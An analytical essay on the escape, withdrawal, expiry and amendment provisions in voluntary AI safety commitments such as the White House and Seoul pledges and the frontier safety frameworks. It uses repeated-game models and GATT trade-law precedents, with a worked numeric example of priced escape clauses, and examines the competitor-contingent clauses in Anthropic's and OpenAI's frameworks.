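# Exit and Escape Provisions in Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

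## Voluntary AI safety commitments and the ways out of them

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies to test their most capable models for serious dangers, guard them against theft and misuse, and in some cases hold them back. No court or regulator fully enforces these promises, and each company competes with others that may have promised less. Exit and escape provisions are the written terms that let a company loosen or leave such a promise. International lawyers have long studied similar terms in treaties, because states also make promises that no higher authority can enforce. Some of these provisions seem to help a promise last once it becomes burdensome, while others leave the company with no real obligation.

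Frontier AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build general-purpose models at or near the limit of current ability. Many of them have published a safety framework, a policy stating which dangerous capabilities trigger which safeguards. The company sets a capability threshold, such as being able to help a novice make a known biological weapon, and tests new models against it. If a model crosses the threshold, the company commits to putting certain protections in place before release, or sometimes before further training. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared the twelve frameworks published at the time. Nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight for halting development. A promise to stop training or releasing models until the required safeguards are in place is called a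 pause commitment, and it is potentially the most expensive promise in these frameworks.

Unlike safety frameworks, which each company writes for itself, pledges to governments have a common text that many companies sign. In July 2023 seven companies accepted the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which include outside testing, labels for AI-generated audio and images, and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Nine more companies had joined by July 2024. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four others followed later. The Seoul text, which the policy archive AGORA reproduces in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), links the two kinds of pledge by committing every signatory to publish a safety framework by the next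 summit, in France. It also contains its own pause commitment, in which signatories promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if nothing can keep its risks below the company's thresholds.

California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. Each company still writes its own framework, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains unclear.

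### Why companies are tempted to break a pledge they like

Suppose two rival companies have both promised to delay any model that fails a safety test. Each prefers that both keep the promise rather than that neither does. But each does best by breaking it alone and reaching the market first, and worst by being the only one to keep it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) uses a payoff table of this form to analyse safety as a collective action problem among AI companies.

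| | Company 2 keeps the pledge | Company 2 breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Company 1 keeps the pledge | a | b |
| Company 1 breaks it | c | d |

If Company 1 thinks its rival will keep the pledge with probability p, it does better by keeping the pledge itself when p·a + (1 − p)·b is greater than p·c + (1 − p)·d. Here a and b are Company 1's payoffs from keeping the pledge when its rival keeps it or breaks it, and c and d are its payoffs from breaking the pledge in the same two cases. In a prisoner's dilemma, c > a > d > b, so the condition fails for every value of p. Trust alone doesn't help, because even a company certain that its rival will keep the pledge gains by breaking it.

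Repeated model releases can change this, because a rival can answer a broken pledge by dropping its own. Let δ be the weight a company puts on the next round compared with this one. Keeping the pledge forever is worth a/(1 − δ). Breaking it now, with both companies in breach from the next round on, is worth c + δd/(1 − δ). Keeping the pledge is at least as good as breaking it when δ ≥ (c − a)/(c − d). With made-up payoffs of c = 5, a = 3 and d = 1, the pledge holds if δ is at least 0.5. If the payoff for breaking it rises to c = 9, δ must be at least 0.75. A company with a δ of 0.6 would keep the pledge in the first case and break it in the second, even though its values and patience are the same in both.

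The same arithmetic shows why speed is a problem. Askell and colleagues warned that very rapid AI progress would make the contest more like a single round, because a company that gets far enough ahead need not fear retaliation. They also listed what helps cooperation: trust, large shared gains from mutual restraint, large shared losses from mutual breach, little to gain from cheating, and low exposure, meaning that a company isn't ruined if it keeps its word while others don't. An escape clause mainly reduces exposure, by making b less bad.

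It is debatable whether AI companies face a prisoner's dilemma, and the answer depends on how dangerous they think the technology is. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs under which two careless developers do better in any single round than two careful ones (2 each against 1 each), so a single round is not a dilemma. The dilemma arises only over the whole race, where each player earns 59 if both are careful, and 68 multiplied by the chance of avoiding disaster if both are careless. These payoffs are equal when the risk of disaster is about 13%. Below that risk, two companies that care only about their own payoffs have no shared interest in restraint for a pledge to protect.

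*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continuously choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. When that risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium, meaning the only pattern of play that neither firm would gain by abandoning. When the risk is high, the only equilibrium is "pacing", in which the leader waits for safety to catch up. At intermediate levels of risk, both are equilibria and the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other, so a written pledge matters most there. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can temporarily hide their internal capabilities, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds.

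### Five ways out

Treaty lawyers have a developed vocabulary for the ways a party stops doing what it promised. Helfer's *Flexibility in International Agreements* sorts them by whether one party can act alone or all must decide together, and includes plain noncompliance among them. Five of these ways matter for AI pledges.

An *escape clause* lets a party temporarily suspend an obligation without breaking or leaving the agreement. The event that allows this is called the trigger. Anthropic's framework had such a clause in a footnote until 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, recounts that under the clause's later wording, the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the framework's danger thresholds without equivalent protections.

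An *expiry* provision, or sunset clause, ends an obligation on a set date or when a set event occurs. The 2023 White House commitments, for example, were to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

*Withdrawal* means leaving the agreement altogether, usually after notice. AI companies have mostly not withdrawn, even when they had good occasion to. After the 2024 US election, FedScoop asked sixteen signatories of the White House pledges whether they would stand by them (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). Inflection AI, Scale AI and Nvidia indicated that they would. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, and OpenAI and Amazon spoke in general terms about working with the government. No company announced a withdrawal in the published replies.

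*Amendment* changes a commitment's text and can remove an obligation without any party withdrawing. In February 2025, xAI promised in its framework that outside experts would test its safeguards by attacking them. By August, xAI had replaced that promise with a statement that it "may" show such experts unredacted copies of its publications. Stelling and colleagues, who tracked the change, found no clear justification for it. Anthropic also amended its text to drop its pause commitment in February 2026, but it explained the change at length.

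The last way out is *breach without announcement*, in which a company leaves its commitment unchanged on paper but doesn't follow it. The Seoul signatories are the clearest case. Eight of the twenty had still not published the promised framework in late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six with no published framework (01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI). It adds that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

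These routes are substitutes for one another, which makes each of them hard to design. Helfer describes the same difficulty in treaties. If an exit is too easy, parties use it whenever compliance is inconvenient, and the others stop investing in an agreement they expect to fail. But states may refuse to sign a treaty that is too hard to leave, or sign it and then cheat when compliance suddenly becomes more burdensome. An AI company can easily sign a commitment and then quietly break it, since it faces no consequences until somebody checks.

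### Durable, brittle and empty pledges

A pledge is *durable* if it still constrains a company's behaviour when it becomes hard to keep. It is *brittle* if the company abandons it entirely the first time keeping it becomes seriously difficult. Neither term applies to a pledge that has never been tested in this way. For example, a company that promises to pause at a certain threshold, but has never built a model near it, has so far given no evidence of whether it would keep the promise.

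Some voluntary commitments require so little that companies can keep them without changing what they do. The July 2023 White House text applied its model-specific duties only to models more powerful overall than anything then released, so a company could release a model slightly less powerful than the leader's without those duties applying to it. The eighth commitment was to develop AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, which most of the signatories presumably planned to do anyway as part of their business. Companies' safety frameworks can be just as undemanding. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn largely from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%, and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. Most of the frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when discussing pauses, so a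 company under commercial pressure could decide not to pause and still keep its commitment.

The harder parts of a pledge are a better test of whether companies keep it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all sixteen signatories on their public record up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, but it was only 17% for the security of model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. The low security score is partly an artefact, because the method gives no credit for anything a company keeps private, security teams have good reasons for secrecy, and a few signatories barely develop models. Even the 53% average can't show that the pledge changed anything, because many of these companies might have tested their models and funded safety research without it.

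### What treaties say about leaving, and what the Seoul text says

Even states that are serious about a promise usually leave themselves a written way out. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, Koremenos (2016) counted the exit terms in a random sample of agreements from the United Nations Treaty Series, covering economics, the environment, human rights and security. Escape clauses appear in 19% of them and withdrawal provisions in 70%. Only 13 agreements, about 6% of the sample, have neither of these nor a limited duration. The exact shares depend on the sample, but an earlier one of 142 treaties, cited by Helfer, also found exit clauses in a majority (60%).

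The Seoul text belongs with the 6%, as it has no escape clause, withdrawal clause or end date. The nearest thing to a flexibility term is a sentence in the preamble. Under it, the signatories' "approaches" to the agreed outcomes may evolve as the science does, and they should explain any change publicly. How much this permits is unclear. The outcomes are general, for instance that organisations manage risks effectively, and the promise not to build or release a model that is too dangerous is one of the approaches. A company could therefore drop that promise, publish its reasons and argue that it was still complying with the text.

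Omitting a withdrawal provision also has opposite effects on treaties and voluntary pledges. Koremenos's *The Continent of International Law* notes that the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets the default rules, presumes that a party may not withdraw from a treaty that has no provision for withdrawal. A state that signs such a treaty is more tightly bound than one that signs a treaty with a twelve-month notice clause. Voluntary pledges have no such default, so a company can leave one without a withdrawal provision at any time and without notice. A withdrawal clause in the Seoul text would therefore have made leaving harder.

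### Where the comparison with states breaks down

Voluntary commitments differ most from treaties in how they are amended. A state that wants a weaker treaty obligation has to persuade the other parties, while a company can rewrite its own framework alone. All twelve frameworks that METR compared provide for their own revision. Some set a procedure for it. The 2025 version of Anthropic's, for example, required approval by the board of directors, consultation with an outside trust and a public log of changes. But these checks are inside the company or close to it, and revision is frequent. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026. The power to amend weakens every other exit term, because a demanding trigger on an escape clause or a long notice period for withdrawal constrains little if the company can delete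 the clause first.

A framework often has no counterparty either. States that sign a treaty usually get something from one another and can withdraw it as punishment, which the repeated game above relies on. In a framework, a company makes promises to the public at large, which gave nothing in exchange and has nothing specific to withhold. Employees, customers and legislators may react, but they didn't agree in advance on what counts as a breach or what should follow. The White House and Seoul pledges were made to governments, but the texts required nothing of those governments in return. Governments also change, and the administration that had collected the White House pledges was about to leave office when FedScoop's reporters made their calls in late 2024.

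Monitoring is also weaker than in treaties. Just over half the treaties in Koremenos's sample provide for some monitoring, even if only by self-reporting. Wang and colleagues observe that the White House commitments had no mechanism for checking whether companies carried them out. Their successor, a new voluntary scheme for vetting models, may be even harder for outsiders to check. Forlini (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the White House was keeping the scheme's text private in August 2026.

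The evidence from treaties therefore applies best when several companies make the same commitment and can see whether the others keep it. When one company writes, interprets and revises its own framework, the evidence suggests what other parties would have had to do if the framework had included them.

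## Why a priced escape clause can keep an agreement alive

The threat that rivals will drop their own pledges can keep a company to its pledge only while the temptation to break it is not too strong. If the only response to a breach is to end the pact, it may not survive a single quarter in which one company's investors are about to leave. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, found that governments with this problem would do better to let each other break the rules occasionally in return for a penalty, provided the penalty is neither too low nor too high.

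When two governments promise each other low tariffs, each still faces domestic firms that want protection from imports, and nobody can foresee how hard those firms will push in a given year. Article XIX of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that the World Trade Organization (WTO) took over in 1995, lets a member suspend a tariff promise when an unforeseen surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry, or threatens to. Under the original rules, the member then had to compensate its trading partners, usually by lowering some other tariff, or accept that they would raise tariffs of their own to match. This compensation or retaliation was the price of escape, meaning whatever a party must give up, pay or disclose to use the clause.

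### Bargaining over the price, then living with it

The model has two stages. In the first, the governments bargain over a single price, k, that either of them will pay each time it uses the clause. In the second, with that price in place, they set tariffs over repeated rounds with no fixed end.

Each round is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs D > P > N > S. A government gets D if only it protects its industries, P if both governments keep their tariffs low, N if both protect, and S if only the other protects. Rosendorff and Milner add γ (gamma), the weight a government gives to its own firms' profits, which changes at random every round. A government knows its own γ for the current round but not the other's, and neither knows any future value. The gain from breaking the agreement, B(γ) = D − P, rises with γ, so it also changes from round to round.

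Suppose there is no escape clause and any breach ends cooperation for good. A government will keep its promise in every round only if the future it would lose is worth more than the largest gain it will ever be offered:

max B(γ) < [δ / (1 − δ)] × (P − N)

Here δ is again the weight on the next round, while P and N are averages over all possible shocks. Solving for δ gives the usual condition for a repeated dilemma, with the worst shock as the temptation:

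δ > max B(γ) / (P − N + max B(γ))

An agreement can be well worth keeping in ninety-nine rounds out of a hundred and still be doomed, because the hundredth round will come.

An escape clause gives each government another option: protect its industry for this round, pay k, and go back to low tariffs in the next. The other government doesn't retaliate, since it may want the same tolerance later. Each government then follows a simple rule:

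- If B(γ) is less than k, it keeps its promise, because escaping would cost more than it brings in.
- If B(γ) is at least k, and k is no more than a ceiling K, it pays and escapes.
- If B(γ) and k are both above K, it breaks the agreement and never returns.

The ceiling K is the price at which a government would be indifferent between paying to stay in and abandoning the agreement for good. The more the government would lose if the agreement ended, the higher this price can be.

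If k is very low, no government ever needs to leave, but governments escape so often that the agreement does little to lower tariffs. If k is above K, no government uses the clause, and the first large shock destroys the agreement, as it would without the clause. Rosendorff and Milner find an example of each in the history of fixed exchange rates. The postwar Bretton Woods system let a country devalue in case of "fundamental disequilibrium", a phrase that even economists couldn't define precisely, and they argue that countries used this provision often and cooperated less as a result. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism became steadily stricter about devaluation, until Britain and Italy left it in 1992. These cases illustrate the argument more than they test it, because a currency crisis has many causes.

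The bargaining stage is easy if the two governments are identical. They choose the price k that makes the agreement most valuable to both, or the ceiling, K, if that price would exceed it. A higher price prevents some escapes but makes the remaining ones more expensive. Rosendorff and Milner leave unequal governments for later work, noting only that a country better able to absorb shocks would want a higher price. AI companies also differ in their ability to absorb shocks, and a developer with large cash reserves might agree to a price that would push a smaller one into open breach.

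A priced escape clause doesn't need anyone to enforce its penalty. A government that escapes imposes the penalty on itself in public, because otherwise its escape would count as a breach and it would lose the agreement. An international body only has to confirm that the government has done this and tell the other parties. This makes the design attractive for AI pledges, which have no enforcer, but it also rules out any penalty that outsiders can't observe, such as an unpublished internal review.

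Rosendorff and Milner also argue that the clause makes agreements easier to sign. The political scientist James Fearon had pointed out that the longer an agreement is likely to last, the harder each side will bargain over its terms, since it will be stuck with them. A party that can step out of those terms in a bad year has less reason to hold out. Rosendorff and Milner's second claim is that, with a suitable price, governments with any δ can cooperate, however little they care about the future. They count a paid escape as cooperation, which weakens the claim. A government that barely cares about the future would stay in the agreement only if the price were tiny, and it would then be escaping nearly all the time.

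### A worked example

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, have pledged to delay any model that fails a safety test. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each company gets 3 per period while both keep the pledge, and 1 per period if the pledge collapses and they race. A company that breaks the pledge gains an extra 2 in an ordinary period and an extra 10 in a shock, which hits each company independently with a probability of 0.1 per period. In either case, the other company loses 6. If both break the pledge in the same period, the gains and losses add up. Both companies have a discount factor δ of 0.8, so δ/(1 − δ) is 4.

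Without an escape clause, the future of the pact is worth at most 4 × (3 − 1) = 8 to each company. That is enough to deter a gain of 2 but not a gain of 10. (The condition above requires a δ of more than 10/12, or about 0.83, and theirs is slightly lower.) So the first company to suffer a shock breaks the pledge, which ends the pact. The chance that at least one company suffers a shock in any period is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, so the pact lasts an average of 1/0.19, or a little over five, periods.

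Now add a clause with price k, which the escaping company loses and nobody receives, as in Rosendorff and Milner's model. If the companies use the clause only in shocks, each earns on average

3 + (0.1 × 10) − (0.1 × 6) − 0.1k = 3.4 − 0.1k

per period. The terms are the value of keeping the pledge, the company's own gains from escaping, its losses when the other company escapes, and the price. A company in a shock will pay rather than break out if the price is no more than the future it would forfeit:

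k ≤ 4 × (3.4 − 0.1k − 1) = 9.6 − 0.4k

This holds for any price k up to about 6.9, the ceiling K in this example. The price must also be at least 2, because below that a company gains by escaping even in an ordinary period. The last column of the table gives the total value of each arrangement to one company, with later periods discounted.

| Terms | Ordinary period | Shock | Value to each company |
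|---|---|---|---|
| No pact | race | race | 5 |
| Pact with no clause | keep the pledge | break it, and the pact ends | 11.8 |
| Price of 1 | pay and escape | pay and escape | −6 |
| Price just above 2 | keep the pledge | pay and escape | 16 |
| Price of 5 | keep the pledge | pay and escape | 14.5 |
| Price of 9 | keep the pledge | break it, and the pact ends | 11.8 |

At a price of 5, the pact survives every shock. At a price of 9, a company in trouble does better by defecting than by paying, so the clause changes nothing. A price of 1 gives the worst result. Both companies pay it in every period, and each is also harmed by the other's escape. They average −1.2 per period, compared with 1 if they raced openly, so they would soon drop the pact.

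The best price is the lowest one that stops escapes in ordinary periods, because in this version neither company receives the payment. If the escaping company paid its rival instead, each company would average 3.4 per period whatever the price, and the highest workable price would rise from 6.9 to 9.6. The clause also makes the pact less dependent on patience. With a price just above 2, the pact can survive every shock if δ is at least about 0.48, compared with more than 0.83 without a clause.

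If a company uses the escape clause during a shock, it gains 10 and the other company loses 6, so together they come out 4 ahead. Legal theorists call this efficient breach, where breaking a contract and paying damages is sometimes better for both parties than performing it. But this calculation leaves out the public. If an unsafe release also did more than 4 worth of damage to the public, the clause would still benefit both companies while leaving the world worse off. No choice of k within the workable range corrects this, because the companies consider only their own losses when they set k. This is a reason to combine the price with a floor, a level of safeguards that still applies after a company has used the clause.

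A pact can also survive shocks without an escape clause if the punishment for a breach eventually stops. George Downs and David Rocke studied this in *Optimal Imperfection?* (1995). As Rosendorff and Milner summarise their argument, each state retaliates against a breach for a limited number of periods, and uncertainty about domestic politics leads states to choose shorter punishments and therefore to cooperate less. In the example, one period of racing after a breach would reduce a company's payoff by about 1.5, which is too little to deter an ordinary gain of 2. Two periods would reduce it by about 2.4, which is enough. The pact would then survive shocks and be worth 14.4 to each company, compared with 11.8 when punishment never ends. It would be worth more with a well-priced clause, 16, because retaliation also hurts the company that kept its word.

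### Shocks that hit everyone, and shocks that do not pass

Rosendorff and Milner assume that the two sides' shocks are independent, which seems wrong for AI, where a technical breakthrough or a collapse in funding would hit every developer at once. They say in a footnote that correlated shocks would not change their central result, and the example supports this. If shocks always hit A and B together, each still averages 3.4 − 0.1k under the clause, so the range of workable prices is the same. A pact without a clause lasts longer than it would with independent shocks, ten periods on average instead of five, because fewer periods contain a shock.

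The more troubling assumption is that γ changes afresh every round, so a bad period is probably followed by an ordinary one. Suppose instead that A's shock is permanent, giving it an extra 10 to gain in every period from now on. With a price of 5, A would like to pay every time and collect 3 + 10 − 5 = 8 per period. B would get 3 − 6 = −3 per period by keeping the pledge, compared with 1 by racing, so B will leave. A expects this, so it has no future in the pact to protect and no reason to pay even once, and the escape clause becomes a free exit. Raising the price doesn't help. Only a price above 10 would make A keep the pledge, but the pact is worth at most 8 to A, so A would defect.

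Several of the shocks that AI companies worry about look permanent, or close to it. After a rival releases a dangerous model without safeguards, the trigger in OpenAI's competitor clause, the product stays on the market and the rival keeps its customers. An import surge, by contrast, can subside, and trade law is written on the assumption that it will. Article XIX allows a suspension only as long as needed to prevent or remedy the injury, and the US statute implementing it limits protection to five years, with a possible three-year extension. When the market has changed permanently, an escape clause can give companies time to renegotiate the pledge, but it can't restore the old one.

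Releases may also be irreversible even when the pressure behind them is temporary. In the model, the harm from an escape ends with the round, but a company that publishes a model's weights during a bad quarter can't recall them when business improves. Suppose that each escape by A also leaves B worse off by 1 in every later period. That raises B's loss by 4 to 10, which equals A's gain. If the lasting harm is any larger, every escape leaves the two companies worse off in total, even before counting harm to the public. B gains nothing by leaving in response, since the harm continues whether or not it stays. The pact could therefore survive for years while the damage accumulated, so survival is a poor measure of whether a safety pledge is working.

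Rosendorff and Milner noticed that the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and most of the agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks have no escape clause. Some allow withdrawal after notice and some expire, but none seems to allow a temporary suspension. They attribute this to leaders facing fewer domestic surprises over missiles than over imports. The reason may instead be that a state that suspends an arms limit for a year keeps what it built and learned in that year. If so, a pledge not to release a dangerous model is more like a missile treaty than a tariff agreement, and the case for a temporary way out is weaker than the trade model suggests.

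### When only the escaping party knows how hard-pressed it is

The price is there to keep companies from escaping when they don't need to. A clause that instead allows escape only under severe pressure fails when nobody else can verify the pressure. Bagwell and Staiger (2005) show why in *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade*. In their model, each government has private knowledge of how much pressure it is under. Its partners may see that there is some pressure but can't establish how much. The agreement sets a ceiling on tariffs for normal times and a higher one for exceptional times.

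If a government gives up nothing by using the higher ceiling, this arrangement is no better than a single well-chosen ceiling. Any government that wants a tariff above the lower ceiling will claim that times are exceptional, so only the higher ceiling limits it in practice. This result depends on two assumptions, that the pressure is private and that the agreement sets a maximum tariff rather than an exact one.

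This criticism is serious for any AI safety commitment with an escape clause that a company can invoke on its own judgement. Only the company knows its finances and internal test results, and often only it has studied how dangerous a rival's model is. If it can lower its safeguards without penalty by declaring that the clause's conditions are met, its pledge is worth no more than one that promised the lower safeguards from the start.

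Bagwell and Staiger compare several ways of making escape costly. An agreement could fix the emergency tariff exactly, so that a government using the clause must apply the full amount even if it wants less. A government under mild pressure would then prefer to stay within the normal limit. Alternatively, the escaping government could pay its partner, paying more the further its tariff exceeds the limit. If governments are patient enough, such payments can support the most efficient tariff at every level of pressure, which no other scheme in their paper achieves.

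Bagwell and Staiger also examine a waiting rule, under which a government that has just used the clause can't use it again in the next period. Under a WTO rule of this kind, a member that has protected an industry for a number of years must then leave it without such protection for the same number of years. The risk of needing the clause in the next period and not having it deters governments from using it now. Bagwell and Staiger prove that a waiting rule can work better than a single ceiling, though only when governments are patient, the emergency ceiling is slightly above the normal one, and pressure is evenly distributed or nearly so.

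A waiting rule would suit AI companies better than cash payments between competitors. A company that loosened its safeguards for one model would have to apply them in full to the next, and outsiders could count the models. However, a second severe shock may arrive during the wait. The company would then be in the same position as if the pledge had no escape clause, and in the example above it would defect.

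### Reasons in place of payment

Trade law has moved away from priced escape. In *Seeking Escape* (2009), McGill University's Krzysztof Pelc found that compensation for using the GATT escape clause declined after the 1950s and that scrutiny of a government's reasons replaced it. A government now has to show that its circumstances are exceptional, and other members judge whether they are.

The official record also shows the decline, but puts the sharpest drop somewhat later. The WTO's *Article XIX Emergency Action on Imports of Particular Products* lists 20 cases up to 1987 in which governments agreed on compensation or offered it. Ten were in the 1950s, eight in the 1960s, one in the 1970s and one between 1980 and 1987. Over the longer period from 1947 to 1994, governments used the clause about 150 times. As compensation became rarer, affected exporters more often invoked their right under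 Article XIX to retaliate, so using the clause still had consequences. Since 1995, WTO rules have barred retaliation for the first three years, provided that imports have risen in absolute terms.

If the price had deterred governments from using the escape clause, this last change should have made its use more common. But Bown (2002), in *Why are safeguards under the WTO so unpopular?*, found only 20 uses between 1995 and 2000. In the first three of those years, governments imposed 333 antidumping measures, which are extra duties on goods that a foreign firm allegedly sells at an unfairly low price. Governments had also favored antidumping before the reform, imposing more than 700 such measures between 1987 and 1994 while using Article XIX 18 times.

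Bown's explanation is that governments still had an easier way out than the escape clause. A government could label an ordinary import surge as dumping and owe its partners nothing. If a partner complained, the government might only have to cancel the duty and refund the money, as Australia did to settle a dispute with Switzerland over coated paper. The idea of a price therefore still holds despite Pelc's objection, but the price has to be judged against the burden of the other exits. For an AI company, the easiest exit is usually to rewrite its own framework, which would leave a carefully priced clause as little used as Article XIX.

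Rosendorff and Milner count gathering evidence and defending it in public as costs, so scrutiny is arguably a form of price rather than an alternative to one. But a payment discourages false claims even if nobody can tell which claims are false, whereas scrutiny works only if the judge is competent and willing to refuse.

An early GATT case shows how lenient a judge can be. When the United States withdrew a tariff concession on women's fur felt hats, Czechoslovakia complained, and a working party examined the American reasons in 1951. It agreed that a change in hat fashions was not in itself an unforeseen development. But it held that the Americans could not have foreseen how strongly the change would affect competition, which satisfied the requirement of unforeseen developments. It found the data inconclusive on whether the hat makers had suffered serious injury, but ruled that the United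 States was "entitled to the benefit of any reasonable doubt", a standard that any AI company could meet.

Scrutiny can also be too strict. *The commitment/flexibility tradeoff in trade agreements* attributes the later failure of the escape clause partly to the WTO's dispute body, which overturned many safeguard actions while governments turned to routes with weaker requirements. Demanding reasons can therefore fail in the same two ways as demanding money, since every excuse passes if the standard is too low and parties under pressure bypass the clause if it is too high.

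Maggi and Staiger (2011), in *Optimal Design of Trade Agreements in the Presence of Renegotiation*, offer a different account of why payments faded. Governments usually compensate each other through retaliatory tariffs, which are wasteful, and rarely in cash. In their model, a rule that lets a party break its promise and pay damages is best when the promise's future value is very uncertain. When there is less uncertainty, it is better to give one side a firm right that the other can remove only by negotiation, and if such a right is the best design, it leads to no payments at all. Many legal scholars believe that trade law moved over time from the first kind of rule towards the second, which would then have made payments dwindle. Maggi and Staiger also find that where damages are the better rule, they should be less than full compensation. By their argument, AI pledges are good candidates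 for a price, since few areas are more uncertain, but the price need not fully compensate rivals.

The GATT's security exception is hard to reconcile with the view that costless exit destroys an agreement. It lets a member take any action that "it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in wartime or another international emergency. Pelc (2016), in *The Twin GATT Exceptions*, calls it possibly the least constrained exception in the trade regime, with no evident cost and no effective check, and asks why it did not bring the system down. In *The Bad News*, another chapter of the same book, he argues that unconstrained flexibility acts as a tax on trade even if nobody uses it, because it makes traders uncertain whether a promise will hold. A costless clause in an AI pledge could have a similar effect. Rivals would rely less on a company's restraint from the first day, whether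 or not the company ever invoked the clause.

### Whether a way out leads to deeper promises

The price of an escape clause is worth discussing only if the clause brings some benefit. One supposed benefit is that parties promise more when they know they can get out. Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, tested this on the WTO, using antidumping as their measure of flexibility because it is the main way members escape. The treaty gives all members the same right to use antidumping, but a state can do so only if it has set up a domestic antidumping mechanism. They could therefore compare states that were able to use this exit with states that were not.

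Simply comparing states with and without antidumping laws would mislead, since a government that already plans to open its markets has a reason to pass such a law first. The study therefore modelled the decision to adopt a law together with the law's effects. States that joined the WTO were more likely to adopt one. After correcting for this, states with an antidumping law were significantly more likely to join, to accept tighter limits on their tariffs, and to charge lower tariffs in practice.

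The finding on actual tariffs matters because a tariff limit can do little to constrain a state. *How States Ration Flexibility* (2011) points out that most WTO members could raise their duties considerably without exceeding their limits, and that some could double their protection overnight. An effect only on the limits might therefore have meant little, but Kucik and Reinhardt found that states with a way out also had lower actual tariffs. It is harder to judge how far their correction removes the selection effects common in treaty data.

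Their result supports the idea that an exit encourages deeper promises, but not the idea that the exit must be hard to use, because antidumping is easier to use than Article XIX. Antidumping still requires a government to open an investigation and domestic firms to produce evidence of injury. By Bown's figures, governments opened 1,586 investigations from 1987 to 1994 and imposed about 700 measures, so a large share of the investigations led to no measure. An AI company that can loosen its safeguards without anyone else's approval faces no such investigation, and nothing in the trade evidence suggests that this freedom will lead it to promise more or keep more of its promises.

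## Clauses that loosen a pledge when competitors do less

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published safety frameworks that contain competitor-contingent commitments, in which some safeguards depend on what rival developers do. The reasonable fear behind these commitments is that a careful company will lose its place to a careless one, but a clause about adjusting to rivals can permit almost anything. How much it permits depends on what triggers it, what evidence the company needs, who decides, what the company must disclose, how far it may lower its safeguards, and when it must restore them.

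### From rogue states to ordinary rivals

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 allowed a "substantial loosening" of its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". Its example was a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent unless it was stopped. AI also had to be useful in stopping it. Anthropic would loosen the restrictions only in consultation with governments, and would make its case publicly as far as it could.

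A competitor with poor safeguards would not have met this test. The clause resembled the GATT's security exception more than its import clause, because it dealt with emergencies rather than market share. But it did not limit how far the restrictions could be loosened, or for how long. *Responsible Scaling*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), noted that the policy mentioned communicating with governments only in this narrow case. It urged companies to say in advance when they would alert the authorities to a risk.

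The October 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced the emergency clause with a much broader one, in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. The new clause applied if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" in that case, because its own models would add little to the danger. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

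The duty to seek regulation is an unusual condition for escape because meeting it might remove the reason for escaping. A fine paid to a rival doesn't make the careless developer any safer, whereas regulation could force it to improve. This matters when the shock is permanent, because an ordinary clause that requires only a payment fails in that case. But "invest significantly" is hard to measure, and the footnote sets no standard of evidence, no floor and no end date. Anthropic could have acted on a forecast of what a rival was about to do.

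### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI added its own clause in April 2025. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2* distinguishes High capability, which could worsen existing routes to severe harm, from Critical capability, which could open new ones. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development too. If another frontier developer develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, provided that it meets four conditions:

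- It rigorously confirms that this has happened.
- It assesses that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to validate this.

OpenAI's clause is better than Anthropic's footnote because it requires evidence of something that has already happened and limits the adjustment to the capability area in question. A rival's carelessness with a biology model, for example, would not excuse weaker cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions only rivals that release a high-risk system, while the framework itself also covers rivals that merely develop one. The difference may matter little in practice, since OpenAI would struggle to confirm rigorously what a competitor has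 developed but not released.

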